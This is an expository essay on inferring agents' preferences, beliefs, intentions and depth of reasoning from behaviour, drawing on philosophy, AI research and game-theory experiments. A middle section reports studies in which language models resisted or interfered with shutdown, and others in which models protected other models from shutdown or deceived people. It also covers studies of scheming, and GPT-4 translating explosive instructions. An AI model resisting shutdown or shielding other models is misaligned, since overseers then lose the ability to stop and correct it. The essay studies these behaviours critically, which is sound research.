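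In the first row, the reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The second row reverses both. The third pairs a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that produces her policy for any reward. Every reward function fits her behaviour when combined with some planner.

An observer can reverse a sensible explanation in the same way. If her behaviour fits liking dry hair and planning fairly well, it also fits hating dry hair and planning badly to the same degree. The exponential formula for inverse planning has this ambiguity too, because changing the signs of both β and the costs leaves every probability unchanged. Observers avoid it by assuming that β is positive.

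Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule these out, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three explanations in the table needs only that program and a few more lines, so all three are about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing a sensible explanation adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish a set of preferences from its opposite.

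The proof requires a programming language in which these operations are short. In a contrived language, the true explanation could be a single character and all the others enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine.

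The claim about length is a conjecture, and it could be wrong if people's brains work by planning towards goals. The shortest program for a person's policy might then plan towards goals too, which would make the sensible explanation about as short as the others, but simplicity still would not favour it over them.

A mistaken inference could be serious for a machine built to give people what they want. Without any information about how people plan, the machine cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever it does, its loss under at least one of those functions will be at least half the worst possible loss.

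Yet people regularly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions *normative* and argue that people cannot have learned them from observation alone. The assumptions are presumably safer to make about another person than about an unfamiliar kind of agent.

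### A rational agent in a new situation

Suppose the observer knows what an agent wants and that it plans perfectly. Its beliefs may still be uncertain in ways that matter. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this case for AI systems under three assumptions:

- The system chooses whatever maximises its expected utility according to an internal causal model of the world.
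- The observer can see how much utility each outcome gives it.
- Its beliefs about the effects of each decision match what happens in the environment where the observer has watched it. They call this *grounding*.

The observer wants to predict what the system will do when part of that environment changes.

In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In the appendix's figures, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients are naturally at a certain level. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that puts everyone at that level. The table shows how many of 100 such patients each treatment would help, according to two models that the AI might have learned.

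| Model and treatment | 40 patients naturally at this level | 60 patients put there by the drug | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, treatment 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Model 1, treatment 1 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Model 2, treatment 0 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Model 2, treatment 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

An AI with the first model would prescribe treatment 1, and an AI with the second would prescribe treatment 0. Both models fit all the existing data because they differ only on the 60 patients whom nobody has yet seen at this blood pressure.

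Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. Some alternative must do better in its worst possible case than that decision does in its best. If the outcome is simply success or failure and the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment 0 when

P(this blood pressure and success, under treatment 1) + P(this blood pressure and failure, under treatment 0) − 1 > 0.

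Here the left side is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Treatment 1 could succeed as little as 40% of the time, if it helps none of the 60 unseen patients, and treatment 0 could succeed as much as 80% of the time, if it helps all of them, so the AI might choose treatment 0. The same calculation for ruling out treatment 1 gives −0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

The prediction would be easier if the new situation were more like the old one. Suppose 90% of patients were naturally at this blood pressure, and treatment 1 cured all of them while treatment 0 cured a third. Treatment 1 would then succeed at least 90% of the time and treatment 0 at most 40%, so the AI would certainly not choose treatment 0. If the AI learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can never rule out any decision.

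Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. For example, the AI might pursue its own notion of a patient's health instead of the measured outcome. If the observer knows that the two agree in at least 90% of the cases measured as healthy, the −0.4 in the example falls to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how they are related, it falls to −1, meaning the observer has learned nothing.

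Bellot and colleagues also claim in their introduction that behaviour alone cannot reveal how fair or harmful an AI believes its decisions to be. Their theorems support this more strongly for fairness than for harm. By their definition, an AI believes its decision is fair if it expects that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as the other sex. The observed data don't show how the same patient would have done in the other group. Whatever the AI does, it could therefore believe its decision is perfectly fair or very unfair.

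Harm here means how much better the patient would have done under a default decision. The observer has data about both treatments, which limits what the AI can believe. Treatment 0 works for 40% of the original patients, and treatment 1 fails for 40%. Choosing treatment 1 instead of treatment 0 harms only the patients who are in both groups, so a grounded AI must believe that this choice harms between 0% and 40% of the original patients. That range is wide, but the theorem on harm shows that behaviour constrains the AI's beliefs, contrary to the claim in the introduction.

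### Learning more from other situations and goals

Varying the environment can show how strong a preference is, as well as which outcome the agent prefers. Suppose someone walks to café A unless it is more than 300 metres further away than café B, in which case they walk to B. Going to A rather than B is then worth an extra 300 metres of walking to them. One walk would show only which café they preferred at those distances.

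Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh published a more general result in 2016, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite. If an observer sees an agent's best policy in environments that cover every way actions could lead to outcomes, only one reward function fits, apart from an arbitrary zero and unit. The observer has to assume that the agent plans optimally in all of them, which also rules out false beliefs. The walker's choices, for example, reveal the value of café A only if the walker knows how far away it is. The result does not help if the agent's planner is unknown, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies.

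For the medical AI, Bellot and colleagues show that data from several environments can narrow the range of possible predictions, if the AI's beliefs are accurate in each. The most useful place to watch it would be a ward where patients already take the second drug. Such comparisons are hard to arrange for a person, but researchers can rerun an AI model after editing the evidence it sees.

Observers can also vary the goal. Inverse planning uses a known world and a policy to infer a goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead use known goals and a policy to recover how the world works. They assume that the agent accepts a goal as an instruction and can see the full state of its environment, which has a finite number of states, fixed rules and a route from every state to every other. They also assume that for every goal with up to n steps, the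 agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

The observer gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and notes which way it tries. For example, to find out how often a stiff door opens when a robot pushes it, the observer could tell the robot to push ten times and achieve one of two results, "more than six openings" or "six or fewer". The robot has to show with its first move which result it is aiming for. If it chooses "more than six", but chooses "seven or fewer" when the dividing line moves up by one, the door probably opens about seven times in ten.

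If P is the true probability that an action has a given result, Richens and colleagues prove that the observer's estimate will be wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5, an agent that performs perfectly on goals of up to 101 steps gives an estimate within 0.07 of the truth. An agent guaranteed only half the best possible success rate gives one within 0.1. The estimates improve as the goals get longer. But the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

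Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals of every length, so it did not meet the theorem's condition. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, to random behaviour and to less general agents.

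The original procedure recovers facts about the environment, which match the agent's beliefs only if those beliefs are accurate. To recover false beliefs as well, the observer must instead assume that the agent's policy is close to the best one under its *own* model of the world. The same procedure then returns that model, including its mistakes. An agent that knows a lot but plans badly may not meet either condition, and the observer could underestimate what it knows.

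Even with a perfectly recovered model of this kind, the hospital could not predict what its medical AI will do. The model gives the probability of each result after each action, including how often a blood pressure and an outcome occur together, but it does not determine whether one causes the other. These probabilities are all the same in the two models in the hospital example. Richens and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt in which causal knowledge can be recovered, provided the agent adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment.

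## How is an intended outcome told apart from a side effect?

The woman who left her umbrella at home ended up with free hands and wet hair. Even if she foresaw both, she may have intended only one, and her neighbour needs some way to tell which.

### Reasons and plans

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason. The question does not apply if the agent can truthfully answer "I didn't know I was doing that."

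In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps water into the tank of a house, knowing that somebody has poisoned it. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. He does each thing for the sake of the next, so he intends all of them. Suppose instead that pumping is his ordinary job, and when someone asks why he is poisoning the household, he replies that he doesn't care about that and only wants his pay. Anscombe counts the poisoning as something this man knows he is doing but does not intend, though he may still be very much to blame for it.

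The poisoner, who intends the household's deaths, and the worker, who only expects them, move their arms in the same way, and the poisoner may lie about his reasons. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats an intention as a commitment that a person plans around, so an observer can look for signs of that planning. Someone can want both a late drink and an early night, but to intend one is to have settled on it and to plan accordingly. The poisoner will work out how to get enough poison into the tank, reject any plan that would take the household away for the weekend, and add more poison if the dose seems too weak. The worker will do none of these things, even though he expects the same deaths.

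### Would the agent still do it?

An observer who can change the situation can test more directly whether an outcome is intended, by making it certain or impossible whatever the agent does and seeing whether the agent still acts.

Suppose both men learn that the household has already swallowed a fatal dose of something else. The poisoner can stop pumping, because what he wanted will happen anyway, but the worker carries on because he still wants to be paid. The result is the same if they learn instead that a filter removes the poison before it reaches the house. In both cases, pumping no longer affects whether the household dies, so anyone who keeps pumping must have another reason. But if the men will be paid for the day whether or not they pump, the worker goes home and the poisoner stays.

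The men have to know about the change, because the poisoner will go on pumping if somebody fits the filter in secret. The change must also affect only the poison. If keeping the poison out means locking the pump-house, both men stop and the observer cannot tell them apart.

### The test in mathematical form

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, state the test for agents that maximise expected utility. An action *a* passes the test for a set of outcomes if

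expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of the best alternative, with those outcomes fixed as *a* would have left them

and if this is not true of any smaller set within it. The agent intends to affect everything in such a set.

One of their examples shows why the definition needs sets. Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and going to jail is worth −200. Suppose the bomb would certainly kill both of them and planting it carries a 10% chance of jail. Planting the bomb has an expected utility of 100 − 20 = 80. In a second version, Louis wants both of them dead and values each death at 50. The table compares planting the bomb with doing nothing.

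| Who will die anyway | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Plant 80, do nothing 0 | Plant 80, do nothing 0 |
| Rufus | Plant 80, do nothing 100 | Plant 80, do nothing 50 |
| Sibella | Plant 80, do nothing 0 | Plant 80, do nothing 50 |
| Both | Plant 80, do nothing 100 | Plant 80, do nothing 100 |

In the first version, Louis would call off the attack if Rufus were going to die anyway, but not if only Sibella were going to die anyway. He therefore intends Rufus's death, and Sibella's is a side effect. In the second version, he would still attack if only one of them were going to die anyway, so testing each outcome separately would imply that he intends neither death. He would call off the attack only if both were going to die anyway, so the definition counts both deaths as intended.

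Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require an intended result to be the best one that the agent thought possible. If a surgeon removes part of a cancer patient's lung and the patient dies, the surgeon did operate to affect whether the patient lived, but only survival counts as intended.

Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on which alternative the observer has in mind. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a second job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

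Whether an outcome counts as intended can also depend on how finely the observer divides up events. In a variant of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man and stop. If the observer treats "the trolley hits him" and "he dies" as separate outcomes, the bystander intends the collision but not the death, because the collision would stop the trolley even if the man survived. If the observer treats them as one outcome, the bystander intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and suggest treating them as one outcome when the bystander cannot imagine the man surviving. That seems reasonable, but the observer must then know how the agent sees the situation before applying the test.

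### Testing intention from behaviour

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition and corrects a fault in it. For example, an algorithm that picks videos might gain utility when the user keeps watching. Its best possible outcome is for the user to fall asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user falls asleep. The paper instead counts an outcome as intended only in circumstances where the agent believes its choice makes a difference.

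In the simplest case, a man called Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. Lawyers may still say he intended the damage indirectly, because one legal notion of intent includes side effects that are almost certain.

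The definition also covers means to an end. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to get beans, run the machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. It intends each of these, because it would skip any step that would happen anyway.

The test so far requires the observer to know the agent's beliefs and utilities. Ward and colleagues also give a version that uses only behaviour, in which the observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent's policy changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and takes the action under study only when it gains something by it. Assuming that the agent plans perfectly avoids the problem of inferring its preferences without knowing how it plans.

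The behavioural version has been applied to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One AI agent had trained only on levels where the coin was at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the right-hand end, so collecting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change course.

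Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it began dropping hints about yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple, as one would expect if it intended the user to say "banana".

Another of their cases is harder to explain. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. GPT-4 behaved differently once the outcome was guaranteed, so the test implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, in which case teaching the user was unintentional. Or it may have known all along, and the extra sentence made it give more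 weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. If so, they say, the teaching may have been intentional.

Either way, the sentence did more than set the outcome. This is a general problem with language models, because observers often change a model's situation by changing the text it reads, and the new text can also change what the model notices or how it understands its instructions.

### The dispute over shutdown

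In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. The models were solving maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown before they had finished. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts that Palisade tested thirteen leading models, and that the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

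Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when told that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, but only 2% of the time when told that the instruction took priority over everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment with the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports how often the model immediately complied with the shutdown in 1,000 runs of each version of the experiment.

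| Version of the experiment | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

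These figures are not comparable with Palisade's, because the researchers counted any other action, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, as a failure to comply. They found that o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in the last three versions.

Google DeepMind concluded that the models had conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority. It considered the experiment evidence that unclear instructions can cause accidents, but not strong evidence that models pursue survival for its own sake. Palisade agreed that ambiguity might play a part but, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, held that explanations such as ambiguity and survival behaviour "can't be the whole explanation".

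The version with the shutdown after the task comes closest to the test of intention. A model that wanted to stay on only to finish the maths would then have no reason to resist, so resistance would suggest that it wanted to stay on for its own sake. All three models complied every time, which is evidence against a strong drive to survive. Google DeepMind accepts that they could still have a mild preference for staying on, too weak to override an instruction.

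The original resistance may still have been intended. The coffee robot avoids being switched off because it cannot otherwise fetch the coffee, and this is intentional under Ward and colleagues' definition. Gemini's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting, fits the same pattern. When Gemini failed to comply after an advance instruction, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. Ambiguous instructions can explain why a model put the task first, and the model may then have resisted shutdown in order to finish it.

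In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that this is the behaviour safety researchers have long worried about. Staying on is useful for almost any goal, so a model could conclude in each new task that it should avoid shutdown. On this view, clear instructions would stop the resistance only while the model gave priority to following them. Someone in the same thread replied that a model whose goals come from its instructions is much less dangerous than one with lasting goals of its own, because its users can tell it to prioritise allowing shutdown.

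The disagreement is therefore partly about whether such instructions will keep working. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, the model on which Palisade's clarifications had worked least well. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, reports that most models became more likely to resist when the instruction was moved to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to outrank the user's. Ambiguity does not easily explain that result. The move may explain why Live Science reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions, while Thorstad reports that it fell.

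Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that this tells us much about catastrophes. Palisade studied a single task in which nobody would come to harm, and after clarification most of the remaining resistance came from one model. Gemini may not have believed the shutdown was real. When it had no advance instruction to allow shutdown, it wondered in a third of its failures to comply whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. When it had that instruction, there were fewer failures, but it wondered this in 89% of them.

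### The comparison with ape language

People readily see purposes in moving triangles, and researchers can make the same mistake with AI models. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. One of its examples is Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. This looked like a new phrase, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

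Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in much of the work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and language that assumes intentions. They suggest a harmless equivalent of the shutdown experiment, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If it wavers between them, nobody will think it dangerous, yet it is responding to conflicting directions just as a model does when told both to finish a task and to shut down.

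The comparison tests whether the threat of shutdown matters. If models waver equally often over desserts, the shutdown experiment gives no special evidence of self-preservation. But similar rates would not make the resistance harmless, since a model that stays on because it misread its instructions is still running. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that such a model can do damage but worry less about it than about one that forms harmful goals without instruction. They also say that scheming may well be possible and that their aim is better evidence.

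Defenders of such experiments answer that a single example can disprove the claim that a model always behaves well. They also argue that the language of beliefs and desires may accurately describe the character a model is playing. Neither argument establishes how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, which Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to measure.

### Changing one thing at a time

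Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, gave language models 76 scenarios designed to elicit behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving people. One version of Qwen3 proposed or endorsed such behaviour in about 82% of its answers when the prompt ended by encouraging it to protect its ability to act, and in about 3% when the ending forbade such behaviour. Because these were written answers and one of the endings invited the behaviour, the experiment mostly shows how much a few sentences in a prompt can change a model's answers.

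Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models tried to protect other models from shutdown, even though the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. If so, conflict with a heavily emphasised task cannot explain every case. Something else in the scenarios may still have suggested the behaviour. In one, the model had a history of friendly dealings with the model it protected.

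The largest study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, comes from Summerfield's own institute, AISI. It covers more than 600,000 runs with 23 models in 11 settings. The researchers switched 12 features of each situation on and off at random and measured how often models broke norms or went against people's intentions. Six features were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals, such as whether humans were monitoring it or had aims that conflicted with its own. The other six included clearer instructions and the scenario's date.

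Strategic features accounted for about half of the changes in behaviour, and the other features for the rest. Giving a model an explicit goal, or a conflict with its operators' goals, each raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour roughly 1.5-fold. This suggests that models were partly acting as if they had aims of their own, and that unclear instructions do not fully explain the behaviour. The even split is weaker evidence, because a different choice of features could have changed it. AISI also cannot say why a conflict of goals has this effect. The model may be pursuing its own goal, or the conflict may simply draw its attention to an opportunity to misbehave.

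The same uncertainty arose when GPT-4 refused to translate the instructions for the explosive. *Why Did My Model Do That?* investigated several such cases and found that editing the prompt or environment was by far the best way to check a suspected motive. But it can be hard to know what an edit has changed, so the paper looks for agreement between several methods. It traced one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to an unexpected motive, which was to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that had been constructed for the model.

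## How can an observer tell how far ahead an agent thinks?

Two agents can want the same thing, believe the same facts and still act differently because one of them thinks further ahead. An observer who overlooks this may mistake a short-sighted move for evidence of a strange goal. Inverse planning can allow for agents with limited foresight, but the observer then has to estimate the limit. In a game, the limit can be how many steps of "she thinks that I think" a player follows, or how many moves ahead the player searches.

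### Guessing what others will guess

In a game that the economist Rosemarie Nagel made famous in 1995, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds. Economists describe players' reasoning in *levels*. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and may pick any number, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

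| Level | Average expected from the others | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anything (50 on average) |
| 1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |

When players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, each further step of reasoning multiplies the guess by two thirds, so the guesses approach 0, the game's only equilibrium. Alaoui and Penta (2014) note in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* that real guesses cluster around particular numbers, and that the clusters move down when the fraction is smaller. This suggests that people reason in steps, but an observer can count the steps only by knowing the starting guess, which is what players expect a level-0 player to pick. If they start from 100, the first three steps lead to 67, 44 and 30, but if they start from 50, one step leads to 33. A guess of 31 could therefore reflect roughly one step or three.

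Even when the starting point is clear, an observer may not be able to tell whether an agent cannot reason further or sees no benefit in doing so. Suppose Ann guesses 33. She may be unable to reason past the first step, or she may have followed the chain all the way to 0 and decided that the others will guess at random, which makes 33 her best choice. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, argue that the levels reported from experiments reflect both people's capacity to reason and their beliefs about their opponents. If people play at a higher level in one experiment than in another, they may be thinking harder, or they may just expect their opponents to reason further.

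### Ring games

In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) arranged four players in a ring to avoid having to guess where the steps begin. Each player chooses one of three actions, and their earnings depend on their own action and that of the next player in the ring. Player 1's earnings therefore depend partly on player 2's action, and player 4's partly on player 1's.

In Kneeland's experiment, subjects played two versions of a four-player game from all four positions. In each version, player 4 has one action that earns the most whatever player 1 does. Kneeland changed only player 4's earnings between versions, so that a different action became the best one.

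A subject in position 4 should therefore change her action between versions because her own earnings have changed. A subject in position 3 has the same earnings table in both versions, so her only reason to change is that she expects player 4 to change. This means she thinks player 4 is rational, in the sense of choosing whatever pays best given what player 4 expects. A subject in position 2 has to think that player 3 will reason this way about player 4, and a subject in position 1 has to think that player 2 will expect this of player 3.

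| Position in which the subject changes her action | What this implies | Share who got at least this far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | She is rational | 93% |
| 3 as well | She believes others are rational | 71% |
| 2 as well | She believes that others believe this too | 44% |
| 1 as well | She goes at least one step further | 22% |

Kneeland's *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (2015) reports data for 116 subjects, of whom 79 fit one of the table's four patterns exactly. Kneeland assigned another 30 to a pattern by allowing for errors, and classed the other seven as not rational.

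The ring game shows how far people rely on one another's rationality, but not why they stop there. A subject who never changes her action in position 3 may be unable to work out what player 4 will do, or she may doubt that player 4 is paying attention.

In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) found a way to identify some of the players who doubt that their opponent is rational. In their two-player illustration, player 1 has an action that gives her the highest payoff whatever player 2 does, and her actions swap labels between the two versions of the game. Player 2's payoff table stays the same. If he is sure that she is rational, his best action is *b* in the first version and *a* in the second. If he thinks her choices have nothing to do with her payoffs, he has no reason to change his action.

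Now suppose he thinks there is one chance in five that she follows an odd rule, such as taking any action that could pay 6 because 6 is her lucky number. In the first version, *b* pays him 16 if she is rational and 2 if she follows the rule, while *d* pays 14 and 20. The expected payoffs are

*b*: 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 2 = 13.2

*d*: 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 20 = 15.2

so he plays *d*, then *a* in the second version. An observer who sees this pair of actions can tell that he has considered how her payoffs affect her choice, even though he does not take her rationality for granted.

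In the experiment, 60% of subjects reasoned about other players further than they trusted those players to be rational, so an inability to think about other people's thinking cannot explain why these subjects stopped where they did. They also earned more on average than the rest, so their doubts may have been sensible. *Bounded Reasoning* (Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland, 2016), an earlier analysis of Kneeland's data, found the same kind of gap in 47% of the subjects who had seemed to stop after one or two steps. Simulated players who only made random mistakes did not reproduce the pattern.

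This method can show that a person is able to reason more deeply than they did, but not that they have reached their limit. *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* tests for that limit by adding ring games in which the players move in sequence. Playing at the same level as before takes one more step of reasoning in these games, so anyone already at their limit should fail to do it. More than half of the subjects at levels 2 and 3 failed. Scores on a separate test of cognitive ability supported the division between subjects who had reached their limit and those who had not.

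These findings conflict less than they seem to. The sequential games test how many best replies a person can chain together. Friedenberg and Kneeland test only whether a person can consider that someone else has a method, which is probably much easier.

### Changing the stakes and the opponent

Alaoui and Penta treat thinking as a kind of work. Each further step costs some effort and brings some expected benefit, and a player stops when the next step is not worth the effort. This sets the player's limit in that game. How the player acts also depends on the opponent:

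level played = the smaller of (own limit) and (level expected of the opponent + 1)

A player who can follow five steps of reasoning but expects a level-2 opponent will play at level 3. An observer can therefore change the stakes to learn about the player's reasoning limit, and change the opponent to learn about the player's expectations.

In the experiment, two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens, worth five euro cents each. Naming a number one below the opponent's earns a bonus of 20 tokens, and matching the opponent's number earns a bonus of 10. A player who ignores the opponent names 20. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, so each number from 12 to 19 corresponds to a single level of reasoning.

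The subjects were 120 students in Barcelona. In half the sessions, the researchers grouped them by degree, with maths and sciences in one group and humanities in the other. In the rest, they grouped students by whether they scored high or low on a test of strategic and logical puzzles. The students knew which group each opponent came from. In some rounds, the bonus for being one below was 80 tokens instead of 20. The table gives the average number named; lower numbers mean more steps.

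| Opponent | Sciences or high scorers, bonus 20 | Same group, bonus 80 | Humanities or low scorers, bonus 20 | Same group, bonus 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From own group | 17.3 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| From the other group | 17.7 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| From the other group, playing someone in that group | 18.0 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 15.5 |

In the last row, the student plays against a number that the opponent chose for a different game. This tests whether the student considers what the opponent believes about his own opponent.

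The larger bonus lowered the average in every row, by between half a step and nearly one and a half steps. The opponent had less effect. With the small bonus, the science students and high scorers played at a shallower level against the other group than against their own, though the evidence is clear only for the last row. This difference disappeared with the larger bonus. The humanities students and low scorers played much the same against either group.

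These numbers are a poor measure of ability. An observer who used them that way would conclude that the humanities students and low scorers were the deeper thinkers, when stopping early was often the better decision. The most profitable choice was usually 17 or 18, and 11, the equilibrium, earned the least in nearly every version.

A larger bonus could also lead a student to name a lower number without thinking any further ahead, because it makes the gamble more attractive. Suppose a student thinks the opponent will name 20 with probability 0.4, 19 with probability 0.5 and 18 with probability 0.1. With the small bonus, naming 19 is worth 19 + 8 + 5 = 32 tokens on average, and naming 18 is worth 18 + 10 + 1 = 29. With the large bonus, naming 19 is worth 56 and naming 18 is worth 59, so the student switches from 19 to 18 with the same beliefs about the opponent.

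A later experiment avoids this problem by keeping the payoffs fixed. In *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2017) gave 80 of the students a tutorial that explained how the chain of best replies leads to 11 but not how people actually play. The students then played again against opponents who had not had the tutorial. Anyone whose earlier choice depended only on expectations about the opponent should have named the same number as before.

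Many did not. The science students and high scorers went down by 0.71 on average against opponents from their own group, and the humanities students and low scorers went down by 0.85. The humanities students and low scorers went down by 1.92 against the supposedly stronger group. Their own understanding had evidently held back at least some of these students. The science students and high scorers showed no significant change against the supposedly weaker group, as expected if they were already playing below their limit.

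The tutorial may also have nudged students towards 11 by making it look like the right answer. But that nudge should have worked against every opponent, and the tutorial had little effect when students expected a weak one.

### Estimating a level from repeated play

When the same players meet many times, an observer can use Bayes' rule to compare possible levels of reasoning. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, simulated two hunters moving along a line of 16 positions. Either hunter can catch the rabbit at position 4 alone. The stag at position 12 is worth more, but they can catch it only together. Hunters who ignore each other's goals tend to end up at the rabbit, while hunters who reason several steps about each other go for the stag. The correct level became clear after about sixty moves.

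Yoshida and colleagues also show that hunters who do not reason about each other at all can behave exactly like hunters who do, if their payoffs include some concern for each other. Sixty moves are therefore enough only if the observer already knows what the hunters want, because otherwise the observer could mistake kindness for strategic depth.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, propose a simple rule for artificial agents that need to keep track of an opponent's average level:

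new estimate = (a + sum of the levels seen) ÷ (b + number of rounds)

Here a ÷ b is the starting estimate, and a larger b makes the estimate slower to change. If a is 3 and b is 2, the agent's estimate starts at 1.5. After rounds at levels 2, 2 and 3, it is (3 + 2 + 2 + 3) ÷ (2 + 3) = 2. This estimates the level the opponent played, so it will understate the opponent's capacity if the opponent is playing at a lower level than it could because it expects the agent to play at a low level.

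### Looking ahead in a sequence of moves

In board games, thinking ahead means working through possible moves and replies. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated how far people think ahead in a two-player game. Players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are simple, but the game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so even a strong player has room to plan more deeply.

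The researchers built a model player that chooses a move as follows:

1. It scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces and giving each pattern a weight.
2. It considers possible moves and the opponent's replies, extending whichever line of play currently looks best for both sides and dropping unpromising ones.
3. Its scores contain some random error, and it sometimes overlooks a pattern altogether.
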